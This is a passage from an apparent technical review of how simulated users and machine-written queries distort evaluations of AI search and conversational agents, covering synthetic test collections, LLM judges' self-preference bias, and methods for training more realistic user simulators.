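Logs, annotators' queries and laboratory queries are therefore not interchangeable. A log contains queries that people wrote in their own words for their own needs, and it shows how often each need occurs, but it doesn't record the intent behind each query. Annotators' queries come with the known intent that an evaluation needs, but the way the task presents that intent affects the wording. Laboratory participants can also explain their choices, as the 64 people in Abu Onq and colleagues' study did, but they are few and search for things the researchers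 chose.

A company's own data may not show how people use AI search. Kerhoas (2026), in *AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports*, examined more than 400 advertising accounts and found no clear shift towards longer queries. Kerhoas attributes this to a gap in what the reports include, but it could also mean that few of these advertisers' customers write long queries. The reports alone can't show which explanation is right.

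The form of a query can also determine whether an AI system answers it. Grossman and colleagues took 1,000 questions that people had asked and used Gemini to turn them into keywords, so that "when was the first cell phone call made" became "first cell phone call". Google showed an AI Overview for 86.2% of the questions and 76.5% of the keyword versions. Longer queries also triggered AI Overviews more often. The rate was 51.5% on a sample of 5,000 real queries and 17.4% on keyword searches from Amazon shoppers. A developer who tests such a system only with full questions will therefore see AI answers much more often than its users do, and learn little about the results pages without them.

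## What unrealistic queries do to evaluation scores

A gap between simulated and real queries matters to a developer only if it changes an evaluation's result. The wrong mix of intents can shift one system's score by 20 points, as in the example of hotel prices and couples' reviews, and can make the worse of two systems score higher.

### A score is a weighted average

Suppose that people who type *Hawaii honeymoon* want packages, reviews or the weather. A search system's average score over all their searches equals the sum of its scores on each intent, weighted by how common the intent is:

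score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

Here w is an intent's share of real searches and s is the system's score on it. A simulated set has shares of its own, and these silently replace the real ones. A simulator that writes equally many queries for each intent gives each a weight of one third. In this invented case, that changes the winner:

| | Real share | Simulated share | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
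| Packages | 80% | 33.3% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reviews | 15% | 33.3% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Weather | 5% | 33.3% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Score with real shares | | | 0.795 | 0.780 |
| Score with simulated shares | | | 0.533 | 0.733 |

The developer would pick the wrong system even though every score on an individual intent is correct. Giving the three intents equal shares lowers A's score by 0.262 and B's by only 0.047, because A's quality varies more from one intent to another. A system that did equally well on all three intents would get the same score with any weights.

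A's real lead is also fragile. If reviews stay three times as common as weather, A wins only while packages make up more than about 76% of searches. A developer with no log can still calculate this threshold, and then needs only a rough idea of whether the share of package searches among real users is above or below it.

Wording is the other source of error. Let v be an intent's simulated share and t the system's score on the simulated queries for it. Then:

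simulated score − real score = Σ (v − w)s + Σ v(t − s)

The first sum is the error from the mix of intents, and the second is the error from the wording. Suppose a simulator gets the share of each intent right but writes clearer queries about packages than people do. The clearer wording raises B's score on those queries from 0.8 to 0.85 and leaves A's at 0.9. B now has the higher overall score, 0.820 to A's 0.795.

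Kucia and Gawlik's test of a university chatbot shows both errors in a real system. They compared three set-ups for finding the right page. Two matched only meaning, using different databases, and a hybrid also matched words with BM25. They scored each set-up by the share of questions for which the right page was among the top five results.

| | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
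|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning only, first database | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Meaning only, second database | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, second database | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

A developer with only the generated questions would choose the hybrid, which takes eight times as long as the fastest set-up and does no better for students. Kucia and Gawlik say that the ranking reverses, but the gap between 0.545 and 0.527 is only three questions out of 165, so it is safer to say that the hybrid's advantage disappears. Kucia and Gawlik attribute this to question length. Students' questions averaged 6.8 words and generated ones 15.7, which gives BM25 more words to match.

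The mix of topics can't explain the whole drop, because scores also fell within six of the seven largest topics that both sets shared. But the mix has a large effect of its own. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five pages students needed most would score 0.545 on the students' questions, as much as the best real set-up, and 0.233 on the generated ones. (It would need hindsight to know which five pages those are.)

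### What an evaluation can still do when it is wrong

Unrealistic queries can make scores too high or too low, put systems in the wrong order, or mislead a developer about a group of users. These errors can occur separately. In the earlier example of four systems with a tau of 1, the scores were wrong but the order was right. If simulated queries move system A's score from 0.795 to 0.785 and system B's from 0.780 to 0.790, both scores are nearly right but the order is wrong. With the stereotyped simulator of retirees and students, the overall score shifted only slightly, but the gap between the groups was badly wrong.

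| Use of the evaluation | Wrong level | Wrong order of systems | Wrong picture of a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | Still works | Still works | Still works |
| Choosing between systems | Works if the error is equal for all systems | Fails | Works for users as a whole |
| Deciding whether a system is good enough to launch | Fails | Works if the level is right | Works for users as a whole |
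| Deciding which users need improvements | Works if the error is equal for all groups | Works for a given system | Fails |

Finding failures survives every column because it needs only plausible queries, although a failure on an intent that the simulator never produces stays hidden.

### Test collections with machine-written queries

Most direct evidence on these errors comes from test collections. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2024) uses queries generated from passages, not from imagined users. GPT-4 discarded the poor passages from a random sample of 1,000 in a Microsoft web collection. GPT-4 and T5, a smaller Google model, then wrote a query that each remaining passage would answer. Professional assessors reviewed 97 of the queries and kept 31. These went into the 2023 TREC contest alongside 51 real queries, and human assessors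 graded the results for both.

Systems of every type scored higher on the synthetic queries, but the 31 systems ranked similarly on both sets. Kendall's tau was 0.82, which means that 43 of the 465 pairs of systems swapped places. When GPT-4 also graded the results for the synthetic queries, tau with the fully human evaluation was 0.86. But tau fell to 0.16 when only the passage each query was generated from counted as relevant, so it is risky to generate queries from documents and treat the source document as the only right answer.

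Assessors threw out two thirds of the queries they reviewed, including those with too few or too many relevant passages, so the result is weak evidence about raw model output. The small number of queries may partly explain why tau fell below the usual 0.9 threshold. Two sets of 31 and 51 real queries would also rank the systems somewhat differently, and the study didn't measure by how much.

*SynDL* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) followed with a much larger collection of 1,988 queries from five years of the contest, with GPT-4's grades for 637,063 query-passage pairs. The 37 systems from the 2019 contest ranked in much the same order as with human grades (tau 0.86). However, this mainly tests GPT-4 as a judge, because people wrote about three quarters of the queries.

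In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, the group (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) returned to the 82 queries from the 2023 contest. They fitted a statistical model to 5,740 scores, one for each combination of query, system and judge (human or GPT-4), to separate the effects of the query's author from those of the judge. When people judged the results, GPT-4's queries gave an nDCG 0.059 higher than other queries of the same length and difficulty. GPT-4 also graded passages about 0.28 higher than people did on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers conclude that the bias can matter for absolute scores but may matter less for comparing systems.

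GPT-4 and T5 wrote these queries from a passage, without a persona, so the studies show the effect of having a model write test queries but not of having it simulate a population of users. The demographic rewrites by Alaofi and colleagues did involve personas, and they changed the rankings somewhat more.

The contests also scored ranked lists, and an AI search system writes an answer. A closer test is that of van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, who had GPT-4o write 100 questions from each of four document collections and compared them with about as many human questions. They scored the written answers in two experiments:

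- With one model writing the answers and four different retrieval settings, the two kinds of question mostly agreed on the order. Tau averaged 0.84 on one measure of word overlap with a reference answer, and 0.67 on a measure of similar meaning.
- With one retrieval setting and five different models writing the answers, agreement was poor, and on some measures the order was partly reversed.

The agreement in the first experiment may have been easy to achieve, because retrieving more text usually helped and almost any sensible questions would show that. With four settings, a tau of 0.67 means just one pair was swapped in the ranking. The second experiment is more worrying for AI search, where the decision is often which model to use. Van Elburg and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's style favoured some models, and that its questions set a different task from the human ones, which were often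 vaguer. Scores were again higher on the synthetic questions, and *AutoSim* also reports overestimated retrieval scores.

### When one model writes, answers and grades

If a developer uses the same model family to write the test queries, answer them in the search system, and grade the answers, the evaluation becomes circular. The queries may favor topics the model handles well and wording it processes easily, and the grading may miss errors because the grader is prone to the same ones.

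In *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models wrote tests in mathematics and language understanding, and all seven took them. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the group's average. A model's relative score was higher on its own test than on tests written by people, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

They found that wrong answer keys explained 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, since a model that writes a wrong answer into the key tends to give the same wrong answer in the test. The choice of questions and the style of wording explained the rest. If search works the same way, having a model grade its own answers is riskier than having it write the queries.

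*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found a bias strong enough to change how systems rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and graded all three models' translations into English. On average, each model ranked itself first. The model that wrote the texts still had some advantage when an independent program scored the translations, but the advantage was larger when that model also did the grading.

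The bias nearly vanished for English source texts. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that a model writing in a language it handles poorly falls back on repetitive phrases, which it then translates better than other models do. A simulator of English-speaking searchers therefore probably carries less of this bias than a simulator of Bemba speakers. Even in English, though, GPT-4.1 ranked itself about a fifth of a place higher on chat prompts than the other two models ranked it.

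Evidence from search is more mixed. Rahmani and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4's queries didn't systematically favour systems built on GPT models, and *SynDL* reached the same conclusion about GPT-4's grades. But the 2025 analysis, on the same 82 queries, found an advantage for GPT-based systems when GPT-4 graded. The advantage was 0.032 on mean average precision, a score for ranked lists, and a statistically insignificant 0.018 on nDCG. The data are the same, so the results differ because the 2025 analysis was more sensitive to a small effect.

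Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found a much larger effect. They reordered BM25's top 100 results with seven language-model rankers and, separately, with an "oracle" that sorted them by human grades. On the 2019 contest queries, the oracle scored an nDCG of 0.892 under human grades and the best model scored 0.747. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, the model scored higher than the oracle, 0.947 to 0.864.

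That comparison overstates the bias. The oracle is perfect only by the contest assessors' grades, and any second judge, human or not, would disagree with some of those grades and lower the oracle's score. A second set of human grades would show how much of the reversal is due to language models. Balog and colleagues had Gemini rewrite the passages and found no sign that the Gemini judge was biased toward text written by Gemini models.

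Using different model families for the three jobs is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Gemini also placed rankers built on the older T5 above the oracle. Yuan and colleagues had several models write tests, reword one another's questions and correct one another's answer keys, which raised the correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833. Where a search log exists, evidence from real users addresses the problem more directly. In *As It Was*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2026) gave a model that judges Spotify's search results a summary of what past users had done after similar queries. Its judgments then matched the result of a live A/B test more often, though agreement remained moderate.

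### Changing only the simulated user

Test collections can't show what happens when a simulated user holds a conversation. The best evidence on that comes from customer service, where an AI agent looks up orders, applies a shop's policies and changes a database. These tasks aren't searches, but the logic of the evaluation is the same.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used the 115 retail tasks of a benchmark called τ-bench, in which a language model plays the customer. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the customer. Each figure is the agent's average success rate over three runs:

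| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The same agent's score therefore differs by up to nine points depending on which model simulates the customer. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because results varied by about three points between runs with either Claude model and the gap is between the highest and lowest of four scores. Sonnet 4.5 may also have seen the benchmark in its training data, which would be another way for the choice of simulated user to affect the score.

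Seshadri and colleagues then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks that GPT-4o, playing both roles, had always failed to tasks it had always completed, so the simulated success rate averaged 50%. With American participants the average was 45.2%, which was close to the simulated figure because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. At the level where simulation gave 0%, the success rate with people was 30.8%, and at the level where simulation gave 60%, it was 39.0%.

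Some of the error at the extremes comes from how the researchers picked the tasks. A task that succeeds one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and would then count as always failing. Running the simulated customers again on the same 18 tasks would have shown how much of the gap comes from this selection.

The simulated customer also couldn't reveal a gap between groups that appeared in the human results, because it had the same manner for everyone. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The overall difference remained significant after controlling for age, education and experience with AI, though dialect and race can't be separated in this sample.

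Conversations with human users also failed for different reasons than simulated ones. In a sample of 45 failed conversations of each kind, the user was at fault in 62% of the human conversations and 40% of the simulated ones. Real customers forget or misread requests, but participants paid to role-play a customer may do so more often than someone who actually wants a refund.

A larger study had a similar result. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people work through all 165 tasks of τ-bench with GPT-5.2 as the agent, then replaced the people with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose models were easier for the agent to deal with than people were. They were polite and gave their details early, and only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared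 with 29% of people's. The agent did worse with four models trained to imitate users than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following. Simulated queries for AI search may make a system look better in the same way, by supplying details that a person would leave out.

### Whether agreement on the order is enough

Many researchers share Balog and Zhai's view that a test can compare systems well without getting their exact scores right. *STCALIR* (2026), a test collection for Algerian legal search, accordingly treats a high tau, meaning close agreement between two rankings of the systems, as validating the test. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (2026) applies the same view to simulated queries that imitate people who have forgotten the name of the thing they want. It treats these queries as realistic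 if 27 search systems rank in nearly the same order on them as on real queries.

The view holds when the systems differ widely. It is much weaker when a developer has to choose between good systems, because tau counts every pair equally and most pairs are easy to order. Suppose a test ranks 30 systems, placing 25 of them correctly but listing the best five in reverse order. Only 10 of the 435 pairs are wrong, so tau is 0.95, yet the fifth-best system comes first.

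Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, found something similar in *SynDL*. On nDCG, system rankings based on GPT-4's grades had a tau of 0.80 to 0.90 with those based on human grades. But on a 0-to-1 measure of agreement that mainly counts the first few places in the rankings, scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.97 depending on the year, and some systems moved more than 40 places. Among pairs of systems for which human grades showed no significant difference, GPT-4's grades showed one in 36 to 67% of cases, even with equal numbers of queries.

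Those may not all be false alarms, since a pair can differ even when one test fails to separate it. GPT-4 and people also graded different queries, which may explain part of the disagreement. Either way, a developer who used the synthetic collection would often report an improvement that the human collection doesn't support.

Tau also depends on which systems are compared. In the experiment by Balog and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro's ranking of the oracle and five deliberately worsened versions of it agreed fairly well with the human ranking on the 2019 queries (tau 0.60), but across all 14 systems tau was 0.08. A tau measured on one group of systems is therefore a poor guide to tau on another, and a developer's own candidates are usually few and similar to each other.

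A launch decision needs an accurate success rate. If a company launches agents that succeed at least 70% of the time, the agent in *Lost in Simulation* passes when Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2 Thinking simulates the customer and fails when Sonnet 3.7 or GPT-4o does.

Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing systems broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. The size of the smaller set depends on the question. If a system satisfies about 80% of users, 100 real queries can estimate that rate to within about 8 points, which is often enough to catch an inflated score. Detecting the 1.5-point difference between systems A and B would take about 6,000 yes-or-no judgments of each if they answered different queries, and somewhat fewer if they answered the same ones.

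## Prompting the simulator or training it on real queries

Most of the simulators described so far are assistant models instructed to write as a user. Companies train these models to be complete, polite and cooperative, but people typing into a search box are often none of these. A developer who wants more lifelike queries can write a better prompt, train a model on what real users typed, or use a base model, which hasn't been through assistant training. In conversational search, training on real queries has worked much better than prompting, but developers turn to simulation because they lack real queries.

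### Why an assistant makes a poor user

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, tested whether assistant models can stay in the role of a user. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. Someone who wanted to know the answer would have none to give, but GPT-4o, playing the user, offered one in 61% of 2,000 cases. In another test, the assistant couldn't answer and suggested a different topic, and GPT-4o dropped its question 29% of the time. A simulated user who accepts every change of subject won't reveal that an AI search system failed to answer. The smaller GPT-4o mini did better on both tests, so a more capable assistant isn't necessarily a better simulated user.

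Simulated users also ask for things in a different order. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,124 conversations in which 146 people planned trips, recipes, gifts or ways to learn a skill with an AI assistant, and 1,856 in which a language model played the user. The simulated users more often requested a complete plan at the start, while people tended to work step by step, except when planning gifts. The comparison isn't exact, because people talked to assistants from several companies and the simulated users only to GPT models. Even so, a system that can plan a whole honeymoon from one long request may do badly with someone who begins by asking when the rainy season is.

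### What a better prompt can do

One remedy is to describe real users' habits in the prompt. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 909 conversations in which 107 crowd workers used nine AI assistants to get help with a maths problem or to write a document. GPT-4o then simulated the same users. Real messages about maths averaged 15.5 words, while GPT-4o's averaged 87.6 with a plain prompt and 23.5 with the best user profile. For documents, real messages averaged 32.6 words, and GPT-4o's averaged 77.5 with a plain prompt and 58.2 with the best profile.

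The profiles covered what a user knew or wanted, along with habits such as avoiding mathematical notation or making grammar mistakes. They also brought ratings of the simulated conversations closer to human ratings. Dou and colleagues compared ratings across 27 groups of conversations, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. With profiles, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. GPT-4o also did the rating, and its ratings of the real conversations had correlations of only 0.83 and 0.89 with the human ratings, so a perfect simulator might not score much higher than that. A simulated conversation cost at most ten cents, and a real one cost more than five dollars.

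However, GPT-4o wrote each profile from the conversation that the simulator then had to imitate, and a developer with a new product has no such conversations. For maths, profiles that described only how the person interacts worked best, and GPT-4o followed those habits less reliably when the profile included other details.

The strongest case for prompting comes from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), in which a language model repeatedly edits a program that writes user personas. For each task, the program writes ten personas that vary the user's tone, pace and willingness to share information but not the user's goal. A simulator plays them, and the program scores well if the simulated users resemble real ones on 19 features, such as words per message, and also spread across the range of real users. In blind tests, annotators judged the resulting users to be human 80.4% of the time,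 nearly twice as often as they did ordinary simulators.

This approach still needs real data, since the scores for two customer-service tasks depended on 495 real conversations. The 19 features are also mostly counts and rates, which a prompt can match without making the messages realistic.

### Training a model on the user's side of conversations

Naous and colleagues built UserLM-8b by training a model to predict the user's half of a conversation, rather than the assistant's half as is usual. They used 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and people in 192 countries. GPT-4o summarised each user's goal in general terms. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B, a small base model, to predict each user message from the goal and the conversation so far. They also trained it to predict an end marker, so that it could end a conversation.

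| | GPT-4o with a prompt | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Stayed in the user's role | 39% | 94% | – |
| Kept to the original question | 71% | 95% | – |

Naous and colleagues then tested GPT-4o as an assistant to simulated users on 65 maths and programming problems. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower figure more realistic, but no people worked through the same problems, so it could also be too low. UserLM-8b added requirements that weren't in the intent, such as a particular function name, at a rate of 43.8%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. Some of GPT-4o's failures may therefore be due to these added requirements rather than to realistic user behaviour.

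Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant, each practising with a different simulator, and then had 283 people compare the assistants on writing tasks. If a simulator resembles people, practising with it should make an assistant better at helping them. People preferred the assistant that practised with a role-playing model to the untrained original 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant that practised with a model fine-tuned on WildChat users to the original 58% of the time.

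Adding personas to the role-playing model narrowed the gap with the fine-tuned simulator but did not close it. On a benchmark of real requests, the assistant met 53.6% of the requirements after practising with the plain role-player, 57.7% with the most realistic role-player, which used personas, and 61.5% with the fine-tuned simulator. A larger simulator model helped only if it was fine-tuned.

### Base models with a life story

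In the Berkeley dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that researchers have blamed language models in general for faults that come from assistant training. One piece of evidence is the probability that models assign to each token (a word or part of a word) in human messages. On Reddit conversations, the assistant version of Qwen3-14B gave people's text an average probability of about 1.2% per token, compared with about 7.5% for the base version. The assistant version gave its own output about 30%, so it strongly favours a kind of writing that differs from people's.

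Because a prompt alone can't reliably make a base model follow a persona, Kang's method first has the model write a first-person life story in response to an open question such as "Tell me about yourself". Software chooses stories whose narrators match the population of interest, and the base model then answers new questions as a continuation of one of the stories. On three national surveys by the Pew Research Center, the answers were closer to those of real respondents than answers from earlier persona methods. Li and colleagues found the opposite trend: personas drifted further from real people as a model wrote more of each one. The difference may be that base models wrote Kang's stories, and a base model is less likely to give everyone a happy life.

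Base models also drift off topic. To limit this, Kang has a base model write several possible messages and an assistant model choose one without changing it. In conversations about tasks such as booking, this combination matched the order in which people make requests, give information and confirm details more closely than any single model did. But one of the assistant models did better on this test than its own base version.

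Kang tested survey answers, games and conversations, but not searches. A life story gives a narrator opinions and a background, which may affect how a query sounds, but it doesn't specify what the narrator needs to find. A developer would still have to add the Hawaii trip, the budget and the nut allergy.

### How far 24 simulators are from real users

With so many methods available, a common test is useful. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators on 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing:

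1. A language model extracts the user's goal from a real conversation, and the simulator pursues that goal with a fixed assistant.
2. Another model describes how the user behaved in each conversation, including what they asked for, how much background they gave and how they reacted to answers.
3. Software turns the descriptions into embeddings and sorts them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
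4. The score, a relative of KL divergence (lower is closer), compares the share of real and simulated conversations in each cluster.

Mehri and colleagues also compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals, which shows how large a gap to expect even without simulation.

| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
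| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| humanlm-opinion (trained) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b (trained) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |

Even the best simulator's gap is about nine times the human baseline for coding and twenty times for writing. Every simulator had the real user's goal, so the gap comes from how the simulated users behaved. Training was not clearly better than prompting. Both trained simulators are small and did about as well as the largest commercial models, but UserLM-8b came first on writing and only seventh on coding. It had also trained on WildChat conversations that overlap with the test.

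A simple classifier correctly distinguished real from simulated conversations at least 90.9% of the time for every simulator, including UserLM-8b. The classifier used descriptions of how the user behaved over a whole conversation, while the AI-text detector that rated UserLM-8b's first messages as mostly human used only their text.

The clusters also show that, in coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced terse, businesslike users who give orders, and produced too many who greet the assistant, thank it and praise its work. Most simulators made similar mistakes, so swapping one model for another often changes little. Mixing models that behave differently helped somewhat. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each simulated about half of the users, the gap fell to 0.226 for coding and 0.459 for writing.

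### Prompting against training in conversational search

Unlike the two studies of trained simulators, *AutoSim*, by Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), involves search, and it compares prompting with training on the same task. It uses iKAT, a TREC contest in which a person discusses a need with an AI assistant over several messages and the assistant has a list of facts about the person. One part of the simulator writes the user's messages, and another judges whether the passages a search system found would satisfy the user.

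With its default prompt, AutoSim wrote 37.5 words per message, against 12.8 for the real ones, and a classifier told the two apart with an AUC of 0.88. Its messages and the real ones hardly ever retrieved the same passages. The researchers tried three ways to improve the prompt:

- A single line asking for about 12 words and no pleasantries. This matched the simple counts better than anything else they tried, but the AUC stayed above 0.9.
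- An automatic loop. A language model proposed changes to the prompt, and software kept a change only if it did no harm on a separate set of messages. Messages fell to 11.0 words, but 39% were polite, compared with 12% of real ones, and the AUC was about 0.85.
- Examples of real short messages in the prompt. The length was almost right, at 12.3 words, but the AUC was 0.94.

No prompt brought the AUC below about 0.85. The researchers then trained a model, Qwen2.5-3B, which is tiny by current standards:

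1. They fine-tuned it on real iKAT messages, adjusting only a small set of added weights.
2. The model wrote several candidate messages for each point in a conversation.
3. A classifier that had learned to separate real messages from simulated ones scored the candidates, and software kept those that looked most human.
4. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the selected messages.
5. They retrained the classifier on the model's new output, and repeated steps 2 to 5 for four rounds.

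The classifier stays fixed within a round to give the model a steady target. Retraining it between rounds makes it harder for the model to succeed with a single trick.

The AUC fell to 0.45, about what guessing would give. It had already reached 0.45 after step 1, and the four rounds of selection left it between 0.42 and 0.50. Plain fine-tuning on real messages produced nearly all of the drop, so a developer could probably skip the selection rounds. A stronger classifier gave much the same result (0.51), as did repeating the procedure with two larger models.

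The trained model's messages were also better focused than those written with the one-line prompt. Word overlap with a full statement of the need was 0.56 for real follow-up messages, 0.51 for the trained model's and 0.19 for the one-line prompt's. This overlap matters because a short message can still leave out important words. However, the trained model's vocabulary was narrower than people's, with a Distinct-2 score of 0.54 against 0.84. Its messages shared only 17% of their top five retrieved passages with the real ones, far more than the default's 1% but still low.

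Three people also tried to tell simulated users from real ones. They identified the default simulator in 28 to 30 of 30 trials, but the trained one in only 4 to 11. Someone guessing would be right about 15 times and would almost never score as low as 4, so the researchers aren't quite right to conclude that even a person reading the whole conversation can't separate the trained simulator from a real user. The annotators seem to have noticed a difference but judged the simulator more human than the real users. One possible reason is that the contest's organisers wrote the "real" messages, which may be less natural than those of people with needs of their own.

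### What the training did to the scores

Before any training, AutoSim's judge ranked twelve retrieval systems in an order similar to the one based on the contest's human assessors, with a Kendall's tau of 0.66 on the 2023 collection and 0.91 on those of 2024 and 2025. In a repeat of the 2023 test, removing the persona didn't hurt; tau was 0.79 without it and 0.72 with it. Among the six systems closest in quality, tau was 0.87 in 2024 but only 0.33 in 2023.

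These rankings are evidence about the judge, not the simulated queries, because the systems searched with the contest's own queries. To measure how much simulated queries change the level of the scores, the researchers ran the word-matching system BM25 on real and simulated messages and compared the nDCG of the top five results. The table shows how much each simulator inflated the score.

| Who wrote the query | Average words | 2024 (116 turns) | 2023 (41 turns) |
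|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 28 | +0.136 | +0.009 |
| One-line prompt for short messages | 9 | +0.087 | −0.028 |
| Default query, cut to a realistic length | 11 | +0.071 | −0.042 |
| Trained model | 12 | +0.014 | +0.015 |

On the 2024 collection, the overstatement is statistically clear for every version except the trained model. Real messages scored only 0.016 there, so a developer relying on the default simulator would think the system was about nine times better than it was. The real message retrieved nothing relevant on 86% of turns. On those turns, the default simulator's query found something relevant 57% of the time, and the trained model's query did so 14% of the time. On the 2023 collection, where real messages scored higher, at 0.080, no simulator was detectably biased.

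The effect may be smaller in a modern AI search system. A score of 0.016 suggests that BM25 received messages such as "what about the second one?" without the conversation that explains them. Most AI assistants use the earlier conversation to complete such a message before searching. In the 2023 ranking test, BM25 scored 0.225 on queries completed in this way and 0.088 on the raw ones. A system that does this might serve real users much better, which would reduce the advantage of the default simulator, whose messages spell everything out.

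### How much real data is enough

AutoSim's training set must have been small, because the contest's collections contain only hundreds of turns. That is encouraging, but nobody has published a curve showing how realism improves with the number of real queries. Training the same model on 50, 100, 200 and 400 messages and testing each version on the same unseen messages would be an easy way to produce one. More data might also fix the narrow vocabulary.

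A developer who has 300 real queries could also test the system on them directly, which would estimate a satisfaction rate of about 80% to within about 5 points. Training a simulator on them is worthwhile mainly if the developer needs things a fixed list can't provide, such as replies to whatever the system says or queries about a feature that doesn't exist yet. Training also corrects only the error that comes from wording. In AutoSim, the contest supplied the needs, so training did not improve the mix of intents, and 300 queries give only a rough estimate of how common a rare need is.

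The alternative is to use a simulator trained on another system's users. Some evidence suggests that a trained simulator transfers between similar settings. UserLM-8b predicted messages in PRISM, a separate collection of chatbot conversations, less well than those in WildChat, but still far better than the assistant models did. AutoSim learned from the 2023 contest and also matched the length of messages in the 2024 contest. In Suh and colleagues' study, the assistant that had practised with the fine-tuned simulator also did best with a second simulator, trained on conversations from a different period.

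All of these transfers are between similar kinds of conversation. Nobody has tested a simulator trained on chatbot users against a search box's log, where the gap is likely to be wider. A model trained on ChatGPT conversations would probably write far more than the few words that Autotrader's shoppers typed. *Sim4IA-Bench* showed that fine-tuning doesn't always do better, even on search data.

Training on a private log also brings back the privacy problem that simulation was supposed to avoid. About 1.2% of the trained AutoSim model's messages were copies of messages in its training data. This was harmless because the organisers had written those messages for a public contest. With a real query log, the same rate would mean that about 120 of every 10,000 simulated queries were copies of real customers' queries. A developer should remove exact copies before sharing the set and look for near-copies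 that contain names or addresses.

### Checking a simulator before using it

Whichever method a developer chooses, the simulator needs checking. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, propose a procedure with seven parts:

- Persona: a structured description of the user that others can inspect and edit.
- Contract: the constraints of the task, such as a nut allergy that every query about restaurants must respect.
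- Execution: a person and a model do the same task with the same persona.
- Trace: a record of the inputs, the model's version, its output and the reasons it gave.
- Verification: checks on whether the output fits the persona, is believable and treats groups fairly.
- Feedback: evidence of which part failed.
- Refinement: changes to the persona or contract, followed by another run.

When the person's query differs from the model's, the developer has to work out why. The model may have ignored the persona, the persona or contract may have been too vague, the person may have interpreted the role in an unusual way, or the model may have happened to produce a different query that time. The trace would help with cases like the Autotrader query, where Doncaster leaked from the persona into the query.

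The procedure is good at finding the cause of a particular mistake, but it doesn't set a standard for how closely the model must match the person, and Ma, Xu and colleagues warn that one comparison between a person and a model isn't statistical validation. The person is also playing a role, as Autotrader's annotators did when they worked from cards, so a simulator could match the role-player and still behave very differently from real users.

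A stronger check needs some real queries that were not used to write the prompt or train the model. A small number may be enough to choose between simulators, since ranking Autotrader's nine prompts against 156 freely written car searches gave almost the same result as ranking them against 15,304 real ones. The developer can start by splitting the real queries in half and measuring the gap between the halves, as Mehri and colleagues did with two groups of real users. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether a gap of 0.25 between real and simulated queries is small or large. The developer should then train a classifier to tell real queries from simulated ones, keeping all the queries for one need in either the training set or the test set so that the classifier can't succeed by memorising the need.

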